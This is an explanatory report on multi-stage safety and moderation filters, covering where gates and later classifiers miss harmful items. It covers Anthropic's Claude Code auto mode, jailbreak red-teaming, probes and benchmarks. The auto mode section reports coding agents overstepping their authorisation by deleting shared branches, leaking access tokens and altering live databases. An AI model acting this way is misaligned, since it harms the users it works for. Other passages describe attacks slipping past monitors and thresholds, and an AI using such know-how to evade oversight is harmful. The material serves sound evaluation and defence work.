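| | SVM | 10.8% | 61 | 14 |

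In the largest tree, the root causes nearly half of all misses with either method. The better method cuts the root's losses by more than half and later losses by about as much. In the two smaller trees, most misses happen after the root. The worst classifier in the livestock tree is one level below the root, at the entrance to the livestock branch. It had only 83 positive training examples, and it blocks 31% of what belongs in the branch with naive Bayes and 19% with SVMs.

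Lim and colleagues concluded that designers should either take special care with the upper classifiers or let the lower ones re-examine what the upper ones reject. A year later, in *Blocking reduction strategies in hierarchical text classification* (2004), members of the same group tested three remedies. The simplest was to lower the thresholds. All three reduced blocking and improved accuracy on the Reuters stories, and one called restricted voting did best.

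### Why separate models can still win

In the tweet experiment, the three separate models scored higher at every level of the official test set than a single model that made all the decisions together. Their macro-F1 was higher by 1.4 points for whether a tweet is offensive, 7.1 for whether it has a target and 0.7 for the type of target. The separate models had three times as many parameters and took 1.67 times as long per tweet.

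Those scores don't account for error propagation. The second level's test set contains only tweets that really are offensive, and the third level's contains only those that have a target, so the first model's misses don't affect the later models' scores. An operator can use the comparison to see which models are better at each question, but not which system labels more tweets correctly overall.

The leads are also uncertain, because Ren and colleagues trained each design only once for this comparison. When they trained the cascade five times, its second-level score had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so another run could shrink the 7.1-point lead considerably. The cascade's third-level score averaged 0.557 over those runs, below the joint model's 0.583.

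Dai, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Kungfupanda at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, found the opposite at the first level. On the same tweets, training one model on all three levels raised its macro-F1 for offensiveness from 0.820 to 0.834. They had tuned the model on the test set that produced these scores, but it also gained half a point on a newer test set, which the organisers released only after the competition. Joint training can therefore help or hurt the first filter, depending on how the designer does it.

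Ren and colleagues attribute their result to the imbalance at the second level, where targeted tweets outnumber untargeted ones by 7.5 to 1. A separate model can adapt entirely to that problem, whereas a shared one is trained on three tasks at once, and what helps one task may harm another.

A specialised model can also use different evidence. In *Hierarchical Classification of Web Content*, Dumais and Chen sorted pages from a web directory into 13 broad categories and 150 narrower ones. In their flat system, each of the 150 classifiers learned to distinguish its category from all the others. In the staged system, each learned to distinguish its category only from the others in the same broad category. The word "sports" helped the staged system recognise the broad category of sports and recreation and, within shopping, pick out sporting goods. None of the 150 classifiers in the flat system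 used the word, because it appears in too many categories to single out any one.

The staged system reached an F1 of 0.497, 2 points above the flat system's 0.476, with only about a sixth as many comparisons. If the first level had always been right, F1 would have been 0.711, so first-level mistakes lowered it by 21 points. The first-level threshold was already low, at 0.2 compared with 0.5 for the second level. Multiplying the two levels' scores, so that a strong second score could make up for a weak first one, gave an F1 of 0.495, no better than a hard cut-off.

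The same trade-off appears when a large language model does the sorting. In *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, Yoshimura and Kashima (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, assign research abstracts to one of 136 topics within 7 fields. When prompts asked for the field first and then the topic, the model chose the right topic in up to 66.5% of the cases where it had the field right, the highest figure for any type of prompt. But asking for the topic directly gave the best final accuracy, 44.0%. In the stepwise run with the 66.5% figure, the model must therefore have chosen the right field no more than about 66% of the time (0.440 / 0.665). When it named the topic directly, that topic belonged to the right field 71.3% of the time, so this model identified the field more accurately by choosing a topic than by choosing the field first.

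A first filter that only classifies content as harmful or harmless might have the same problem, because a reader often recognises harm by identifying the type of harm. However, the experiment used academic subjects, and a newer model might not show the effect.

Specialisation also requires enough examples. In *An Experimental Study on Large-Scale Web Categorization*, Liu, Yang and colleagues worked with 8,050 categories from the Yahoo! directory. Splitting the task by level made SVMs more accurate and cut their running time on the test documents from 8.4 hours to 10 minutes. But a method that labels each document by looking at the 100 most similar training documents became less accurate, because many branches of the directory contained fewer than 100. A moderation team that builds a separate model for each kind of harm could have the same shortage of examples for the rarest kinds.

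### Fewer missed attacks, more wrong labels

*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues, 2026) does score both designs from end to end. It uses logs from a deliberately vulnerable online shop that the researchers attacked with standard hacking tools. The cascade's first stage separates attacks from normal traffic, and its second assigns each attack to one of six types. The flat classifiers choose among the six types and "normal" in one step. Of the 9,232 events in the test set, about 8,020 are attacks.

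| | Macro-F1 over all seven labels | Attacks labelled normal |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade (LightGBM, then XGBoost) | 0.906 | 131 |
| Flat LightGBM | 0.926 | 143 |
| Flat XGBoost | 0.905 | 174 |

LightGBM and XGBoost are methods that combine many decision trees. The cascade misclassified the fewest attacks as normal, and it raised 12 false alarms, as did flat LightGBM. But it was worse than flat LightGBM at identifying the type of attack. The recall and attack counts for each type imply that the cascade assigned the wrong type to about 350 of the attacks it detected, compared with about 290 for the flat model. The flat model had higher recall on web scanning and on sensitive data exposure, the most common type, although the paper's text reports equal or higher recall for the cascade on every type.

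Alboushy and colleagues prefer the cascade because a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm. But the cascade and flat LightGBM raised the same number of false alarms, so the choice is between fewer missed attacks and fewer mislabelled ones. The cascade's advantage in missed attacks is only 12 events in about 8,020 on a single split of the data, which could easily be chance. The test events come from the same attack sessions as the training events, so every design probably looks better here than it would against a new attacker. The safest conclusion is that a first stage about as capable as the flat model need not miss more attacks than the flat model does.

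### When the gate is much weaker

In the comparisons so far, each first stage used much the same kind of model as the later stages. *WebOverlay* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a far weaker gate at Google. The task was to find web pages on which a cookie notice, login box or other overlay covers the content. The team had a fairly accurate image model and wanted to run it on fewer pages, so they put an older object detector, which needs less compute, in front of it as a gate. They tested the gate at a range of thresholds on 2,364 labelled pages, 420 of them with overlays, and recorded how many pages it forwarded and how many of those had overlays.

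| Pages forwarded to the strong model | Overlays kept |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 74.7% | 86.4% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

When the gate cut the strong model's work by about half, it lost almost a third of the overlays. A gate that forwarded the same share of pages at random would have lost 53%. To keep 95% of the overlays, the gate had to forward so many pages that it saved only 11% of the strong model's work, before counting the gate's own work.

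The cause is poor ranking. Given one page with an overlay and one without, the detector scored the page with the overlay higher only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a threshold low enough to catch the low-scoring overlays also flags most of the clean pages. A second candidate, a small image classifier, scored nearly every page close to 0.5, so it was useless as a gate. Huang and colleagues recommend running the strong model on every page when missed overlays matter, and using the cascade only at peak load.

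Their result is a warning rather than a typical figure, because both gates were older production models that nobody had tuned for this test. A classifier trained specifically to imitate the strong model might rank pages much better. Operators can produce the same table for any gate by running both stages on a labelled sample.

### Applying the results to moderation

The tweet gate chose the more probable of two labels, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A moderation team would normally set a lower threshold and lose fewer harmful items. This would send more items to the next stage. The size of that increase depends on how well the gate ranks items, so the overlay experiment is the better guide to it.

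The share of errors that begin at the gate depends on how common harmful items are, so a figure from one dataset does not apply to another with a different rate of harm. Suppose a gate misses a third of harmful items and wrongly flags an eighth of harmless ones. If a third of all items are harmful, as in the tweet collection, misses make up 57% of the gate's errors. If 1% are harmful, 100,000 items produce about 330 misses and 12,400 false alarms, and misses make up less than 3%. The gate misses a third of the harmful items in both cases, so its miss rate is the figure to compare between systems, provided the harmful items are about equally hard to recognise.

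Strict accuracy is a tougher standard than most moderation policies require. It counts a tweet as a failure if the system labels it offensive but classifies its target as an individual instead of a group, although many services would remove the tweet either way. The measure is lenient in one respect, because inoffensive tweets that any system gets right make up most of the score.

In all these comparisons, the later stages receive little or no information that the first stage lacked. In moderation they often receive more new information, as with the bus message, so a perfect first stage might help moderators more than it would have helped Dumais and Chen. Reuters reporters were also not trying to get past the classifier, whereas people who post abuse often are.

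## Where do systems in use lose harmful cases: at the gate or later?

Companies that run staged filters seldom publish error rates for each stage, in part because nobody checks what the gate passed. Anthropic has published them for one product, the "auto mode" it introduced in March 2026 for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the first filter alone and for the two stages together. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage let more dangerous actions through than the gate did.

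### An approval filter for a coding agent

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic feared that many had stopped paying attention to them. Auto mode leaves the decision to a classifier that runs on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the harm it targets involves no malice. In past incidents, agents deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls such actions "overeager" because the agent is working towards the user's goal but does more than the user authorised.

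The gate receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow. Its instructions are to "err on the side of blocking". If the output is no, the command runs. If it is yes, the same model receives the same text again with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before deciding. Auto mode blocks an action only if both outputs are yes, so this is a serial cascade. Unlike the later stages that handled the bus message, the second stage has no extra information, so its only advantage is that it reasons before deciding.

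Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the contents because they might include instructions planted by an attacker. Putting both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and contents gave the lowest miss rate of any version, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

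### Splitting the misses between the stages

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions flagged | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of every 100 overeager actions, the gate forwards 93.4 and the whole system blocks 83, so the second stage misses 10.4 of the 93.4 it receives. Out of every 100 leaks, the second stage receives 98.2 and misses 3.9.

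Overeager actions: 1 − 0.83 / 0.934 ≈ 11%

Synthetic leaks: 1 − 0.943 / 0.982 ≈ 4%

By this count, the second stage causes 61% of the missed overeager actions and 68% of the missed leaks.

In exchange, the second stage removes about 95% of the gate's false alarms, and auto mode would be hard to use without it. Auto mode stops and asks the user what to do after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At the gate's false alarm rate, harmless actions alone would reach the limit of twenty after about 235 checks. With the second stage, that takes about 5,000. If one action in a thousand were dangerous (an invented rate), the second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms in 10,000 actions and let through about one more dangerous action.

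A better gate could recover only part of the loss. If Anthropic removed the gate and ran the second stage on every action, the miss rate for overeager actions would be between 10.4%, if the second stage caught everything the gate now misses, and 17%, if it caught none of it. The rate would probably be nearer 17%, because the second stage works from the same text under more lenient instructions. A perfect second stage behind the current gate would reduce the miss rate to 6.6%.

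### Fifty-two cases

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means nine misses. The gate's 6.6% miss rate falls between three misses (5.8%) and four (7.7%), possibly because Anthropic averaged several runs. The gate therefore caused three or four of the nine misses and the second stage caused five or six, but another sample of the same size could easily reverse that difference. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30% for the whole system's miss rate and about 2% to 18% for the gate's.

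The leak test gives firmer evidence. The gate missed 18 of the 1,000 attempts, and the second stage released another 39. If the misses are independent, the plausible range for the second stage's share of all misses is 56% to 79%. But synthetic attempts from one generator tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The overeager sample probably makes the gate look better than it is. Anthropic tuned the gate on this test set, so new cases are likely to get past it more often. The 52 actions also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. A quick filter might well miss those too.

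### The rules in front of the gate

Most actions never reach the classifier because a set of allow rules runs first. A built-in list allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Auto mode also allows edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that the user can review them later in version history. Users can also add their own rules. Together, these allow rules are the system's first gate, and the published miss rates do not cover them.

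Dangerous commands are most likely to get through under rules that users write themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written allow rules for shell commands, and that many of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. Auto mode does not apply rules it recognises as this broad, but Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

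File edits are allowed through without a check, but some harmful ones can still be caught later. If the agent writes a harmful script inside the project and then tries to run it, the classifier examines the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. Code review has to catch harmful edits that take effect some other way, for example when a colleague runs the code a week later.

The 52 overeager actions provide little evidence about losses of this kind. An employee can refuse an action only if the software prompts for approval, so an action covered by an allow rule could enter the sample only if it was flagged later.

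### The August follow-up

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team subscribers, after comparing it with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

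Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, but it missed 116 others. Testers refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Asking a person as well would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them more careless than people at their jobs, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch far fewer than auto mode does.

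Anthropic did not break down by stage the 11% that auto mode missed. Comparing that figure with the 17% from March also doesn't measure progress, because a planted command that is clearly dangerous is easier to judge than a real agent's plausible overreach.

A better measure of progress comes from attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On these attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would destroy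 unsaved work. Both stages receive the same text, so either could have benefited from the added context.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But the comparison includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, so it leaves out any harm the pipeline missed. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

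In another test, the company Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that the agent would read. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without any safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch.

### What other developers publish

Papers and system cards (the safety reports that developers publish alongside new models) from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and TikTok describe other staged filters. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TikTok's system for videos. The others protect chatbots and agents against people seeking help with weapons or hacking.

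| System | Gate | Share forwarded | Gate recall in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first cascade | Small language model | About 10% | No |
| Anthropic, production version | Probe | About 5.5% | No |
| OpenAI, biology monitor | Topic classifier | Not published | 96%, for biology as a topic |
| Google, Gemini probes | Probe | About 8%, in tests | Only for the probe used alone |
| TikTok, Filter-And-Refine | Similarity search | 2.5% | No |

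Developers publish the forwarded share more often than the recall because they can calculate it from live traffic without labelling anything. It shows how much work the gate saves but, as the overlay experiment showed, it is a poor measure of how many harmful cases the gate loses.

In Anthropic's first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the gate's threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of attacks in an internal collection, but they gave no percentage. The production version's gate is a probe that forwards about 5.5% of traffic. The system refuses 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the forwarded exchanges. The rest are presumably almost all harmless, but a few wrongly released attacks among them would not show in these figures.

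The production version's final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the second classifier, which should reduce losses at the second stage. If the probe gives a very high score and the second classifier a middling one, the system can still refuse. In auto mode, by contrast, the second stage can overrule the gate completely.

The traffic figures come from a month of running the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic's summary calls this a deployment, but the paper calls it a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores real traffic without acting on it. If that was the case here, attackers would have had no refusals to learn from.

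The closest comparison of systems with and without a gate comes from tests by paid attackers. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability when one method of attack extracted harmful detail on more than five of eight questions about weapons. Attackers found two such methods in 226,000 attempts against a single classifier, and five in 569,000 attempts against the first cascade, which had a gate. Both rates are about nine per million attempts, so the gate did not visibly weaken the defence. With so few events, however, the true rate with a gate could be anywhere from a sixth to ten times the rate without one. The researchers also switched to newer models and changed the questions and rewards between the two tests.

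On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the best probe, working alone, let about 1.4% succeed at a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. A probe used as a gate can have a much lower threshold, so it should miss fewer attacks of this kind. OpenAI has since added similar activation-based classifiers to its safeguards against hacking, starting with GPT-5.6.

### A gate that sorts by topic

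OpenAI does publish a recall for the gate in ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses and acts on the user's behalf, but it measures how well the gate detects biology rather than harm. The gate is a fast classifier that sends any text it labels as biology to a reasoning model, which decides whether the text would help someone make a biological weapon or do other high-risk work. OpenAI's system card gives the gate a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% on texts chosen to resemble live traffic. The gate therefore forwards about 1.3 times as much text as there is biology text in the traffic (0.960 / 0.737), though OpenAI has not published how much that is.

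The gate's recall for dangerous requests could be higher or lower than 96%. A request that names a virus is easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about gardening, but one that hides the virus behind code words is harder. OpenAI also used synthetic labels, which usually means that another model labelled which texts were about biology. If that model failed to label a disguised text as biology, the gate's failure to flag it would not count as a miss.

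The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8%, but OpenAI tested it on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the model. Its recall on ordinary dangerous requests is probably higher. It is therefore not valid to multiply the two stages' figures, which would give 80% for the system and put about four-fifths of the loss at the second stage, much as in auto mode. For the same reason, we can't tell from these figures which stage is weaker.

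OpenAI used the same two models to protect GPT-5 but did not repeat these tests. Participants on Gray Swan, a public red-teaming platform, reported 277 successful jailbreaks of GPT-5 in 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the reported jailbreaks and found that its monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were grading errors, so the monitor would have stopped every harmful answer in the sample. However, the 60 came from only six techniques, and a monitor that stops one example of a technique is likely to stop others.

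The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had details of the monitor that ordinary attackers lack, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI replied that anyone developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account. Attackers on Gray Swan were blocked about once every four messages. A filter that misses one message may therefore still catch its sender through flags on other messages, provided that someone reviews accounts as well as messages. This helps less against an attacker who copies a finished jailbreak from someone else.

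### One system, two weak points

Where Google's system loses harmful cases depends on the kind of attack. Kramár and colleagues used five sets of requests for hacking help to measure the miss rates of their chosen probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that can serve as the second stage.

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe alone | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
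| Requests inside very long documents | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreak techniques | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On stories and gradual conversations, the probe misses about twice as many attacks as the language model, so the gate is more likely to be the weak point. On known jailbreaks, the language model misses more than three times as many attacks as the probe. The cascade limits these later misses by counting a request with a very high probe score as an attack without sending it to the language model.

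These miss rates are for the probe used alone with a single threshold. In the cascade, only requests below a lower threshold pass without further review, so the gate should lose fewer attacks than the table shows. In their main results, Kramár and colleagues do not give the share of attacks below that threshold. They suspect that some of the apparent misses are labelling mistakes.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the cascade did best when it sent about 8% of requests to the language model. They write that it then has a lower miss rate than the language model alone. But the chart they refer to plots a combined error that counts a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so a cascade could improve on that measure while missing more attacks. The error bars are also wide, and the 8% comes from test data. Google uses probes in Gemini, but the paper gives no figures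 from live traffic.

### Testing only what the gate forwards

TikTok's gate compares each new video with a bank of known violating videos and forwards those that resemble one of them. A multimodal language model, which can process both images and text, then examines the forwarded videos. The gate keeps 97.5% of the traffic from reaching the model and cuts computation to 1.5% of what running the model on every video would require.

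To test the language model, Wang and colleagues had people label 50,000 videos drawn from the gate's output. At its best threshold the model reached an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a conventional classifier. That score is compatible with any recall from 44% to 100%, depending on the precision. If recall and precision were equal, the second stage would release almost four in ten of the violating videos it received. An operator could detect this large loss because the labelled sample includes the violating videos that the second stage would release.

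The same sample contains none of the videos that the gate discarded. Wang and colleagues say the gate maintains high recall but report no measurement of it, and they list its "risk of missed detection" among the system's limitations. Of every 100 million uploads, the language model never examines 97.5 million. If one in a thousand of those broke the rules, the gate would have missed 97,500 videos.

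In a live trial covering 12 kinds of violation, the new system took 41% more automatic actions than the old one, and the increase ranged from 22% to 66% depending on the violation. Precision also rose, so the additional actions were not simply false alarms. The old system had evidently been leaving many violations for users or human moderators to find. The number of actions doesn't show how many the new system still leaves for them.

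### Flagged, then allowed

A later stage can lose a case even after correctly identifying the danger. In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier identified what the command would do, such as delete something or overwrite shared code, but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history, which the user had never mentioned. In another, the user had approved a similar action once, and the classifier treated that as standing approval. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose gains outweighed its losses.

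A similar confusion can arise when one agent delegates a task to another. The first agent's instructions appear where a user's messages normally would, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's original request.

People who approve commands by hand make the opposite error, because they often do not identify the danger. Manual approval is also a two-stage filter, because the software stops at every action its rules do not allow and a person then decides whether to approve it. In the August experiment, the first stage lost nothing because the dangerous command always reached the person, but the testers approved 86% of these commands.

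The number of harmless requests seems to be part of the cause. Anthropic found that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Outside the experiment, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can be critical when there is something substantial to read. If the next stage is a person, a gate that flags too much may therefore lower that person's recall as well as cost money.

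When a flag concerns a user rather than a single command, a system can lose a harmful case after the filter catches it, because of the criteria for acting on the flag. OpenAI says its filter found the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and the company banned it, which would count as a success under any measure of recall. But the company did not refer the case to the police, and a more sensitive first filter would not have changed that. OpenAI's description of its decisions cannot show whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

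Published tests rarely cover this last decision. For biological threats, OpenAI says that it bans users who seek dangerous help and "may notify relevant law enforcement" in extreme cases. It tested this process on two days of traffic from its hired attackers. Every attacker active on those days reached the human review queue, and staff banned them all. But the attackers had been assigned to seek dangerous biological information, and the test did not include accounts with a few alarming conversations and no clear plan. Reviewers also had to decide only whether to ban an account, not whether to call the police.

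## Does the gate lose borderline, rare and new harms more than others?

Published recall is an average over every kind of harm in the test, so a gate that catches 95% of harmful items may still miss most cases of one kind. A gate seems most likely to miss borderline items, rare harms, and novel harms (kinds absent from the filter's training data or rules). These get through for different reasons, and the evidence is strongest for novel harms. Some presumably rare harms were among the easiest to catch in recent tests, so rarity matters less than one might expect.

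### Borderline items and the middle label

Most gates learn from yes-or-no labels, which often come from a vote. A post that three of five reviewers would remove gets the same "harmful" label as a post that all five would remove. If one of those three had voted differently, the post would have gotten the opposite label. The labels don't record this disagreement, so the gate can't learn from it.

In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) let annotators label ambiguous conversations "Needs Caution", so each operator could decide later whether to block them. The team, at the chip company Nvidia, had 12 annotators label conversations between people and a chatbot, with at least three annotators for each conversation. Agreement was about 74%. Of the 1,199 test conversations, 639 were unsafe, 412 were safe and 148 (12%) were ambiguous. The prompts came from a collection about harmful requests,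 so the ambiguous share is probably lower in everyday traffic.

How an operator labels those 148 ambiguous conversations can change a gate's measured recall. Suppose a gate flags all 639 unsafe conversations and none of the ambiguous ones. Its recall is 100% if the operator counts the ambiguous ones as safe, but 81% (639 of 787) if the operator counts them as unsafe. Operators therefore need to decide which borderline items a gate should catch before they can measure how many it loses.

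Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of the open filter Llama Guard, one that counted ambiguous conversations as unsafe and one that counted them as safe. The first did better on their own test set, with an F1 of 0.85 against 0.76, but worse on a dataset from OpenAI, with 0.68 against 0.77. On a measure of ranking that does not depend on a threshold, the two versions scored almost the same on all three test sets, so the choice moved the line between safe and unsafe without improving how well the filter ranked conversations.

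The follow-up dataset, *Aegis2.0* (2025), kept the "Needs Caution" label and told annotators to also use it for texts that lacked enough context to judge. But the team counted the label as safe in every experiment the paper reports. A filter trained this way again gives only a yes or no, and it learns to let ambiguous cases through.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes filters that label content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The last label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The Qwen team had few examples of controversial content, so it generated the labels. It had noticed that doubling the proportion of safe training examples changed a filter's verdict on some borderline items from unsafe to safe. The team therefore trained a stricter and a more lenient model on one half of its data and ran both on the other half, then swapped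 the halves and repeated the process. It labelled an item "controversial" if the two models disagreed on it. The label therefore marks items whose verdict depends on the mix of training examples, which may not be the items that human reviewers disagree on.

An operator can count "controversial" as unsafe or as safe. The table compares both choices with a version of the same filter trained on only two labels. The scores are F1 scores out of 100 for classifying user requests.

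| Test set | Two labels only | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

Whether it helps to count controversial requests as safe depends on the test set, because the labellers followed different policies. Doing so gains about 10 points over the two-label version on the two permissive sets but loses 11 on Aegis. The Qwen team's reported averages use whichever choice scored better on each set, so they slightly overstate the filter's performance, although an operator who knows its own policy can also choose well.

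The choice between passing and blocking borderline content matters much less for chatbot responses than for user requests. The Qwen team suggests that some dataset designers let borderline requests through, assuming the chatbot will answer safely, while others block them. A gate that judges requests has to choose before the chatbot answers.

F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports them separately. It is a benchmark of 33 specialised filters and general language models, run by researchers who do not sell such filters. They tested 24 of these systems on user requests, using 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless examples. The largest Qwen3Guard filter caught 94.9% of the harmful requests when its "controversial" label counted as unsafe, but 82.3% when it counted as safe, which raised the miss rate from about 5% to 18%.

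Waibl and colleagues deliberately left borderline requests out of this test, so the filter gave its middle label to about 139 requests that they considered plainly harmful. An operator who lets the middle group through would therefore let through clearly harmful requests too. Blocking the middle group caused no false alarms among the 300 harmless requests, but those were plainly harmless, so the test didn't measure how often blocking would stop harmless requests that look suspicious. The middle label affects an item only if the operator treats that group differently, for instance by sending it to a stronger model.

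A gate is also less consistent when it judges the same item again if that item is close to its threshold. *Escalate or Close*, the study of website attacks, tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a question about a text with a probability. When the researchers repeated 1,813 requests, Jev changed at most 1.6% of its decisions. They also used a search program to edit attacks until each scored just below the threshold. When they submitted those attacks again, Jev flagged them in 60% of its answers. A gate with a stable overall recall may therefore decide almost at random near its threshold.

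An item can be close to the threshold without being borderline for reviewers. Any competent reviewer would have recognised those edited attacks as attacks. A gate can also give a confident score to a post that divides its reviewers. When two models disagree under the same written policy, the cause may lie in the policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave two open models the complete rules of the social network Bluesky. The models usually chose the same label, but in one recurring disagreement the first labelled posts rude and the second labelled them safe. The first tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and the second the exceptions to it.

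The same study suggests that some borderline misses are ordinary errors rather than hard judgment calls. Majumdar and colleagues picked the 1,000 unlabelled posts that most resembled posts Bluesky's moderation had labelled. Their reviewers found that 34.6% of these broke the rules, compared with 2.7% of posts chosen at random. Because the sample included only unlabelled posts, 34.6% isn't the share of all violations that Bluesky missed. Four general models given the written policy caught 84 to 88% of the violations in this set, so a better filter could have caught most of them.

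### Rare harms and the average that hides them

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful messages, of which 900 are insults and 100 are attempts to recruit people into trafficking. Its gate, trained on all types of harm together, catches 97% of the insults and 60% of the recruitment attempts.

900 × 0.97 + 100 × 0.60 = 873 + 60 = 933

The overall recall of 93% does not show that the gate misses 40% of recruitment attempts. These attempts make up a tenth of the harmful content but 40 of the 67 misses. If they made up only a hundredth, overall recall would rise to 96.6%, but the gate would still miss 40% of them.

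Ordinary training encourages this result because it counts all errors equally, whatever the type of harm. Raising recall on the insults from 97% to 99% catches 18 more messages, the same gain as raising recall on the recruitment attempts from 60% to 78%. A team that tracks only the total has no reason to prefer the second improvement, which probably requires collecting new examples.

Even a team that looks for this problem may not find it with a test set of normal size. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, annotators applied the label for criminal planning 2,979 times, threats 91 times and sexual content involving minors 66 times. A random test set of 1,199 conversations with these proportions would contain about three with the last label. If a filter caught two of the three, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on that category would run from 21% to 94%.

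Rare categories can also cause errors after the gate. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that the filter identifies the category of unsafe content well, except for copyright violations, and attributes this exception to their rarity. A later stage might then apply the wrong policy to such items.

BELLS-O avoids small samples by using 100 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. In its results, the rare kinds are not always the ones that gates miss. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests detected for seven of the 11 kinds.

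| Kind of harm | Average of 24 systems | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's moderation service | Microsoft's text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, plagiarism and spam | 66 | 82 | 47 | 21 |
| Hate speech | 73 | 64 | 76 | 90 |
| Fraud and manipulation | 74 | 95 | 38 | 26 |
| Self-harm | 78 | 67 | 87 | 90 |
| Hacking | 86 | 100 | 90 | 7 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats | 91 | 99 | 88 | 51 |
| Harm to minors | 91 | 97 | 95 | 88 |
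| All 11 kinds | 82 | 90 | 74 | 53 |

The systems caught requests for help with a chemical weapon far more often than requests for help with cheating in an exam, even though the weapon requests are presumably far rarer in live traffic. A filter learns from its training data, and developers can write or generate as many examples of a rare harm as they want, which they have good reason to do for the gravest harms. The low score for cheating may reflect policy more than rarity, since many developers may not think it should be blocked.

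Individual systems have large gaps that don't show up in the averages. Waibl and colleagues call a category a blind spot for a system if its detection rate there is at least 20 percentage points below its rate for harm overall. They found 30 blind spots among 494 combinations of system and category, counting requests and responses separately. GPT-5.2 has two, hate speech and self-harm, both in user requests. Its detection rate for self-harm in chatbot responses was 95%.

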